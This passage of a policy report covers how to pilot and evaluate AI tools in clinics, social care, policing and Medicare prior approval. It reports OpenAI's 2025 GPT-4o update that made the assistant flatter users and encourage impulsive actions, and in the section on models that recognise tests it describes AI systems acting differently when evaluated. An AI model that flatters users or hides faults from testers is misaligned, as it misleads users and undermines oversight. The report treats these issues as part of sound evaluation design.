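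Shadow mode showed that, in the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. From March, Penda held coaching sessions, appointed a champion in each clinic, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. That share then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others.

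To measure the quality of care, 108 doctors who did not know which visits had used the tool rated the notes of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

At Penda, a pilot that ended after a month would have found no statistically significant effect on diagnosis or treatment. The later improvement could be due to the coaching, the faster software or simple practice, since all three came at about the same time. In the western US county described earlier, the effect of a child-protection score faded after the early months, so a short pilot can either understate or overstate a tool's lasting effect.

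The doctors judged written notes and never saw the patients. If a prompt leads a clinician to write down something she had already checked, the history looks better but the care has not changed. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. Patients reported no clear difference. Only about 39% answered when Penda telephoned them eight days later, and of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better.

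### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A separate trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

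Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

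Adjustment could reverse the result because the trial randomised clinicians, which left some clinics with far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tend to do worse for other reasons, the tool looks worse in the raw comparison than it should. Comparisons within clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16.

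A panel of six Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But there was no clear improvement in the specific decisions the trial tracked, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for feverish patients or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these patient groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

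The panel also checked the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and judged it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases (4.2%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases and partly in another 57%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It therefore left out much of the coaching that may have explained the March results, and was closer to testing what happens when a clinic simply switches the software on.

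Earlier use may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. All of Penda's clinics had had access to the first version since 2024. If clinicians were randomised without regard to who had been in the spring rollout, about half of the trial's control clinicians who had taken part in that rollout would already have worked with the second version for up to 11 weeks. During those weeks, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

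### Why a modest benefit needs a much larger trial

The researchers planned for a tool that would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The planners multiplied the number by 1.5 to allow for clustering by clinician. The figures in the table include the same correction but don't account for patients who drop out.

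| Treatment failure without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 6,900 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.75% | 139,000 |

Because the formula squares the difference in its denominator, halving the difference more than quadruples the number of patients.

The last row is probably the most realistic. The figures from the spring rollout imply that doctors saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors therefore did no measurable harm within two weeks, and most people with a cold recover whatever the clinician prescribes. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as it did of errors in general, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, also told Michigan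 Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

Deaths and hospital stays are less open to interpretation, but they are even rarer. The trial recorded 31 among the patients it analysed. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in these events would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, so such a trial is conceivable. But at the spring rollout's rates of eligibility, consent and response, collecting 139,000 outcomes would take about two years, and the model would be out of date long before then.

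Measuring outcomes at two weeks also misses some of the tool's possible effects. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate with a yellow signal, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, he might have counted as a treatment success. One case can't show how often this happens, but a trial with longer follow-up might.

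### Invented content in medical and social work notes

AI note-taking tools, or scribes, record a conversation and write a summary for the official file. Their use has grown much faster than the evidence about their errors. The Christian charity CARE (2026), citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use them in social care and that 98% of GPs have access to one through a single supplier. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found mistakes in drug names and diagnoses.

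Some AI scribe errors start with something a person actually said. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe recorded the thumb splint as applied. The recording contained every word needed to avoid the mistake, so better speech recognition alone would not have prevented it.

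Some AI-generated content in records is invented. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and later discovered for herself that a medical letter contained invented drug use. In social care, CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such an entry can influence how the next social worker treats a family, and may eventually affect a risk score that draws on the same records.

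Pilots of AI transcription tools in social work often focus on efficiency. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils, and *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the councils' evaluations put efficiency ahead of the effects on people. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), who works at the institute, argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. But if a pilot measures only the time spent on paperwork, a tool will score better when staff skip checking its output.

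The social workers disagreed about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that individual workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes. That gives them a reason to check, but a tired worker may not remember a 50-minute conversation well enough to notice one false sentence, and an omission is even harder to spot. A council could learn much more by keeping a random sample of recordings, with consent, and paying someone to compare them with the finished notes.

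### Police reports and a match that never took place

Police departments in the United States use similar tools to draft reports from body-camera audio. The main promise is that officers will spend less time writing. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at one department, and found no significant time saving.

Police in Heber City, Utah, were trying out two such products. Local news reported in January 2026 that one draft described an officer turning into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Anyone would notice that error, so it is weak evidence of whether officers notice plausible ones, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person.

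Without the AI's original draft, an evaluator can't count how many mistakes officers corrected, and a court can't tell which words the software wrote. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, the best-known AI tool for writing police reports, was designed not to keep its drafts. California has since passed a law that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. In healthcare, Agweyu and colleagues could trace harmful advice into the final clinical notes only because Penda had stored each draft, the model's response and the finished version.

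West Midlands Police had not piloted Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, when it introduced an error into the force's intelligence. In autumn 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, partly because of that intelligence, which referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, initially told MPs that the error had not come from AI. He corrected this in January 2026 and retired days later.

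The ethics committee that had advised rejecting the force's violence model had no chance to object, because it reviews projects, and an officer's question to an office assistant does not count as one. This use of the assistant was not introduced in stages, so there was no trial or pilot that could have caught the error.

### Why the older designs fit poorly

A silent trial of a ward alert can compare each prediction with what happened to the patient, but open-ended advice usually has no single right answer to compare it with. When two doctors independently judged whether the same Penda visit contained an error, their agreement was only modestly better than chance, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create a false one, but it makes any absolute error rate doubtful.

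Korom and colleagues also used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as a judge, which is cheaper than using doctors. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have judged more consistently, or it may have been biased towards notes shaped by a related OpenAI model. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

Researchers also test a narrow range of qualities. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review of 247 studies published up to early 2025, found that 143 measured accuracy, two measured privacy protection and none measured security.

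Models also change faster than trials finish. According to OpenAI, Penda's spring rollout used a version of its GPT-4o model from August 2024, while the trial that followed used one from May 2025. Enrolment ended three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 and almost a year before the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate. If a model were updated halfway through a stepped-wedge trial, early and late wards would have used different tools, and the standard statistical model would combine them in a single effect.

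A sepsis alert has one function, whereas staff can ask an AI assistant for help with tasks that its pilot did not test. For example, a social worker who uses an assistant to take notes on home visits might also ask it to suggest a care plan. The agency may not know about this unless it reviews what staff ask.

Some doctors already use AI assistants unofficially, but every design in the earlier sections assumes that nobody uses the tool before it is introduced. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024), and one in five said they had used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice. If a hospital now randomised its doctors to an approved assistant or none, some of the control group would probably use another one on their phones. This contamination would shrink any measured benefit or harm.

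### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, under an agreement that relaxes some state rules. Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software could renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. This could considerably benefit patients who run out of a routine medicine because they can't get an appointment.

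Reducing the review as cases accumulate is sensible, but 250 is a small number. If a harmful renewal occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing at least one in the first 250 is 22%. If the doctors find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and higher if they don't recognise every mistake. A doctor who reviews a renewal mostly sees what the patient told the software, so the doctor may also miss a symptom that the software never asked about.

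The count is also a guide to renewal 251 only if it comes from the same system as the first 250. If the company changes the model, the clean record applies only to the old one. Some harms appear only after the review ends, such as kidney damage in a patient who should have had a blood test before continuing a drug.

### Evaluating a tool while it changes

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose letting an AI tool continue to change in response to feedback while a trial measures its effects. They call this "dynamic deployment" and object to the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it and then test it. The trial tests the whole system, including the model, the interface, the users and the routines around them. The idea borrows from adaptive drug trials, in which researchers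 alter doses or drop treatment groups as results arrive, under rules set in advance.

Penda's experience partly supports this. If the company had frozen the tool on 30 January 2025, the trial would have tested a version that gave slow advice and made pointless requests for children's blood pressure. It was clearly better to fix such faults before measuring anything important.

The case against constantly changing a trial is that nobody can say exactly what it has tested. The guideline from Vasey and colleagues, described earlier, raises a similar doubt about large comparative trials. Suppose a tool harms patients in March, an update fixes the fault in April and the trial reports no effect for the year. That result would be correct on average but misleading about both versions. Frequent checking also produces false findings. If researchers test the accumulating data ten times, each at the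 usual 5% level, a tool with no effect has about a 19% chance of appearing to have one at least once. Adaptive trials avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which makes them larger.

Penda allowed a month for repairs before starting the main measurement. As a compromise, an evaluator could do the same for each major update, provided the supplier gives notice and keeps the old version available for comparison.

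A tool that adapts to feedback can go wrong if the feedback is a poor guide to what benefits users, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT made the assistant flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

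OpenAI had staged the release. Its standard tests looked good, and a small share of users seemed to like the new version in a trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no formal test for flattery and went ahead, which it later acknowledged was the wrong decision. The user trial worked as designed, but it measured approval, and users approved of the flattery. By this report's definition, the experts had come close to surfacing the harm, and the failure was largely at the decision gate.

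In Penda's survey, every clinician who had the tool and replied said it improved the care they gave, although 37% of those invited did not reply. The clinicians may be right, but their ratings can't replace checking how patients fared.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model before launch relies on it behaving the same way in tests as in service, which is becoming less safe to assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Such a model might take more care, or hide a fault, when a case looks artificial.

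Mock cases are the easiest for an AI assistant to identify as tests. An invented patient with a tidy history and one deliberate trap does not look like a real Penda visit, whose notes have abbreviations and missing readings. Shadow mode on live cases gives the assistant fewer clues because it receives the same notes it would in service. If it can see later entries in the record, though, it might still detect that nobody acts on its advice. Reviewing a random sample of outputs after ordinary use gives it even fewer clues.

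An AI assistant's scope to behave strategically, such as by acting differently when tested, depends on its task. A scribe that summarises a conversation has little scope to do so, and its errors in service are more likely to come from noise, accents and people changing their minds. An assistant that renews prescriptions or acts in a records system over many steps has more. A good result for such a tool in a separate test environment is weaker evidence than the same result from supervised real work, so evaluators have to rely more on the early live stages to find harm.

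## Rules for pilots and decisions to stop or expand

OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts, while Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check after its pilot. Both had some warning before full rollout, but only Amsterdam had set a standard for the relevant harm in advance. Finding a harm early helps only if someone has both the authority and a reason to act on it.

### How a decision gate works

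An organisation should set its criteria for stopping or expanding a pilot before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent years on a tool can usually find some measure on which it did well. The developers of the West Midlands violence model did this after their first version failed.

One named person must be able to stop the tool, preferably someone whose reputation does not depend on its success. The West Midlands ethics committee, by contrast, could only advise. The pilot also needs limits on its length and on the number of people it affects, and the tool should shut off at either limit unless someone signs a decision to continue.

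Staff also need to be able to return to the old process, and they can lose that option quickly. By the time Epic released its second sepsis model, hospitals relied too heavily on sepsis alerts to test the new version silently.

The gate below is an illustration, with all limits invented. A hospital has already run a deterioration alert in shadow mode. It now shows the alerts on four wards and keeps them hidden on four similar ones, for 12 weeks or until the pilot wards have admitted 2,000 patients, whichever comes first.

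| Measure | Expand to eight wards | Repair and repeat | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged (hidden wards) | 60% or more | 50% to 59% | Below 50% |
| Alerts that are right (hidden wards) | 20% or more | 10% to 19% | Below 10% |
| Alerts per ward per 12-hour shift | 1 or fewer | More than 1, up to 3 | More than 3 |
| Alerts that staff answer within 30 minutes | 80% or more | 60% to 79% | Below 60% |
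| Deaths on the pilot wards, with 60 expected | 69 or fewer | 70 to 79 | 80 or more |

The alert must meet every limit in the first column before its use can expand, and any one result in the last column is enough reason to switch it off. The deputy chief nurse, who had no part in buying the system, can also switch it off on any day without asking the supplier. If nobody has signed a decision two weeks after the pilot ends, the alerts switch off automatically. Nurses continue their usual observation rounds throughout, so they can do without the alerts at short notice.

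The hospital measures accuracy on the wards where the alert is hidden, because treatment distorts the measurement on the others. The limit of 80 deaths is only a backstop, since an alert that raised the death rate from 3% to 4% would reach it only about half the time. A harmless alert would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it by bad luck.

Fixed limits can also be wrong. The pass mark for the English children's services models was arguably too strict, and a hospital might also set a poor limit. It could allow changes to a limit, provided that somebody records the reason before seeing the results.

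### What the rules require

The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Tools for diagnosis, control of health-insurance costs, benefit decisions, crime forecasts and facial recognition are presumed to fall into this category. Federal agencies must test such tools before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and, where appropriate, offer human review and appeals. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a tool that does not comply unless they have granted a waiver.

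Pilots are exempt from the usual practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum gives no numbers for scale or duration. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still follow the usual practices where practicable.

The exemption makes some sense, since an agency cannot know a tool's real effects before anyone has used it. But the agency could still write an impact assessment and hear appeals during a pilot. The officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The exemption does not require anyone to say what result would end the pilot. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must at least list their pilots in an annual inventory and publish a version of it.

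The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the child-protection scores in Los Angeles and Allegheny County or the software that city police buy.

The European Union's AI Act classes many tools in policing, benefits and healthcare as high-risk, but its main requirements for them do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed these requirements in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

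The Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions took effect sooner, on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A company that wants to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market needs a written plan. Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* lists what the plan must contain, including the test's aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring.

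The article, as adopted in 2024, limits a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension, and normally requires informed consent. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people involved and the tester deletes their data afterwards.

These limits are much firmer than the American ones. Until December 2027, however, they seem to give companies an odd incentive to skip formal testing, because a company that formally tests a benefits tool must meet them, while one that launches the same tool without a formal test does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Other laws, such as those on data protection, apply in both cases.

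Britain's medicines regulator set up AI Airlock, a voluntary scheme for medical devices, in 2024. Companies use it to work with the regulator on problems that existing rules handle poorly, such as detecting invented content in an AI-written radiology summary. A place in the scheme does not authorise a product for sale.

The rules for police vary even more. The AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. Exceptions, such as searching for a missing person, need prior approval. The Act also bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will offend. Britain has no statute specifically on live facial recognition. Forces rely on general law, professional guidance and their own policies, one of which the High Court upheld in April 2026. Each force can therefore decide what result, if any, would end a trial.

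Even where a regulator must authorise a tool, authorisation may be weak evidence that the tool helps people. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Twelve devices had trials with posted results, and studies of three had measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

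The study covered one trial register and one database of papers, so it may have missed some studies. Software that only measures the width of a tumour on a scan may also not need a trial that measures deaths. But three is still a very low number. The study suggests this is partly because companies can often get authorisation by showing that a device resembles an existing one, and they have little financial incentive to run a large trial afterwards.

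### Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval

Medicare, the US public health insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, has rarely required doctors to seek approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators and certain knee operations. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), will run until the end of 2031.

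The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out terms from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. Private companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for approval before treatment. The software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, or treat the patient without asking, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

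The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. For each refusal that stands, the payment is roughly

company's share × average past claim × (1 − past refusal rate) × quality adjustment

Adjusting for the past refusal rate excludes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. Suppose the average claim is $1,000, Medicare already refused 3% of such claims, and the company's share is 10% (an invented figure). The company then earns $97 for each refusal that stands, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for each approval.

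CMS takes the payment back if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal. It also audits decisions and pays companies less if they score poorly on quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the programme's records and found that a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the loss by refusing 11% more requests.

The incentive is worst when nobody resubmits or appeals a patient's refused request, because a wrongful refusal then looks like a saving, and only an audit that happens to pick the case could reveal the mistake. A flat fee for each correct decision would avoid this incentive, although Medicare would then pay for reviews that saved it nothing.

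### Warnings before and after the launch

About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was not fully functional or fully tested. CMS kept to the start date. Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready, which was a sensible fallback. But EFF quotes Ohio providers who complained in March of waiting weeks for answers, including one who had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number.

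CMS monitored the companies and sent warnings to four of the six between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three days. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington and demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer. The companies that replied blamed much of the trouble on the rushed start and said they had largely fixed it.

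The letters show that CMS found faults within weeks, though Hanson notes that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. CMS's terms allow it to withhold payment or remove a company, but they set no backlog or refusal rate at which reviews must pause and the old process return. Patients kept waiting while the companies fixed the faults. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell, an opponent of the programme, the University of Washington's hospitals reported in April that approval took 15 to 20 days and that almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections.

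*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, patients in the six pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than trends in the rest of the country would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

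The gap narrowed after the first three months. Doctors may have learned to write better requests, or the early backlog may have only delayed some treatment. Longer follow-up could distinguish these explanations by showing whether injections later rose above the expected level.

The states still outside the programme are a strength of the design because they allow comparison, though CMS did not choose the six participating states at random. Learning which companies' software works will be harder than measuring the programme's overall effect. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company runs its own algorithm. Each company also handles one state, so a bad result in Ohio could be due to Innovaccer or to something about Ohio.

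### Terms for expanding WISeR

Unlike most of the pilots described so far, WISeR is subject to legal conditions for continuing and expanding it. Once a Medicare test has begun, the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation* requires the health secretary to end or change it unless the secretary expects it to save money without lowering quality, or to improve quality without raising spending. Medicare's chief actuary must certify the spending forecast. To expand a test nationwide, the secretary must also find that expansion would not deny or limit patients' benefits, and must issue a formal regulation.

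A similar programme has already met this requirement. Medicare tested prior approval for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips, and its evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* lists only a few programmes, including this one, so expansion is far from automatic.

The law sets no deadline for deciding whether to end a test, and it bars the courts from reviewing a test's scope, duration or expansion. The head of CMS also judges the quality of a programme that CMS itself runs.

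WISeR could grow considerably without ever being assessed for expansion, because its terms let CMS add companies, regions and services during the test. EFF found a planning document from June 2025 that considered more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. CMS had promised to avoid services where delay could put patients at risk, and the waits in the first months are a strong reason to keep that promise.

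Congress could also end the programme. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted along party lines against a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

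### The cost of delay

If a tool saves lives, people may die while a hospital tests it in stages. Kaiser Permanente estimated that its alert system prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, so a long delay could lead to many preventable deaths.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 ward patients a month. It believes a new alert has a 70% chance of preventing three deaths per 1,000 patients and a 30% chance of causing deaths. Staged testing takes six months, during which nobody benefits. It catches a harmful alert half the time and wrongly rejects a good one 5% of the time. The hospital would otherwise use the alert for another five years. The table gives the average result under these assumptions.

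| | Harmful alert causes 1 extra death per 1,000 | Harmful alert causes 2 extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from six months' delay | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Deaths from rejecting a good alert | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Deaths avoided by catching a harmful alert | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Net effect of staging | 8.1 more deaths | 2.7 fewer deaths |

The argument from delay is therefore sometimes right. Assuming a 50% chance of catching the harm is also optimistic, because the illustrative pilot above would have that chance only if there were ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Staging is easier to justify as a way to quickly catch common faults, such as a model that flags every kidney.

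The delay can be shorter than in this example. Patients on the pilot wards get the alert during the test, and a shadow run can overlap with staff training. If a tool has strong evidence from similar hospitals, a few weeks of checking the data feed may be enough. With Utah's prescription renewals, long delays could hurt people who can't get an appointment.

The argument is much weaker for WISeR. A later launch would have cost Medicare some savings and exposed some patients to unnecessary procedures, but CMS had already limited the first phase to services that could wait.

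### Consent and the New Zealand study

Critics also object that pilots experiment on people who never agreed to take part. In 2015 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wanted to test a model that predicted which newborns were likely to suffer abuse. It proposed to score about 60,000 children born that year and check two years later whether the predictions had come true. Anne Tolley, the minister responsible, wrote on the proposal that the children were "not lab rats" and stopped the study.

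Her objection is strong, because officials would have had a list of children their own model classified as in danger and would have used it only to see what happened to them.

The reply is that the children would have received the same services without the study. The scores were also unproven, so acting on them could have sent investigators to the homes of many innocent families. Asking every family for consent would have distorted the test, because the parents with the most to fear from the agency would probably have refused most often.

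The ministry could have avoided much of this dispute by scoring children born two years earlier, using only what agencies had known at their birth, and comparing the scores with what had happened since. Nobody would have had to watch a child in danger. That test would not have checked the live data feed, but a few weeks of hidden scores could have. The ministry stopped the study without an alternative, so it learned nothing more about whether its model worked.

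Lack of consent is usually a stronger objection to an immediate launch than to a pilot, because a launch affects more people without giving them any more choice. A pilot needs a separate justification when it adds a burden, such as withholding a warning. Opting out is practical for an eye test in a clinic, but a pedestrian can avoid a street camera only by taking another route. WISeR patients cannot realistically opt out, because a doctor who skips the prior authorization request risks not being paid.

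When getting consent is impractical, an agency can still tell people about the pilot and offer them a quick review by a person. Speed would be essential in WISeR, because a patient who wins an appeal after two months may have been in pain the whole time.

### Pilots that become permanent

Tools introduced temporarily often stay in use. Los Angeles County's risk label was still a pilot in its fourth year, and four emergency departments kept their septic shock tool after a trial found no benefit. Staff grow used to a tool, managers have already paid for it, and it keeps running unless someone decides to stop it.

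A legal time limit helps, but a single limit does not suit every tool. The AI Act's testing rules, as adopted, allowed at most a year. That is long enough to test a ward alert, but not a child-protection score that predicts outcomes over two years.
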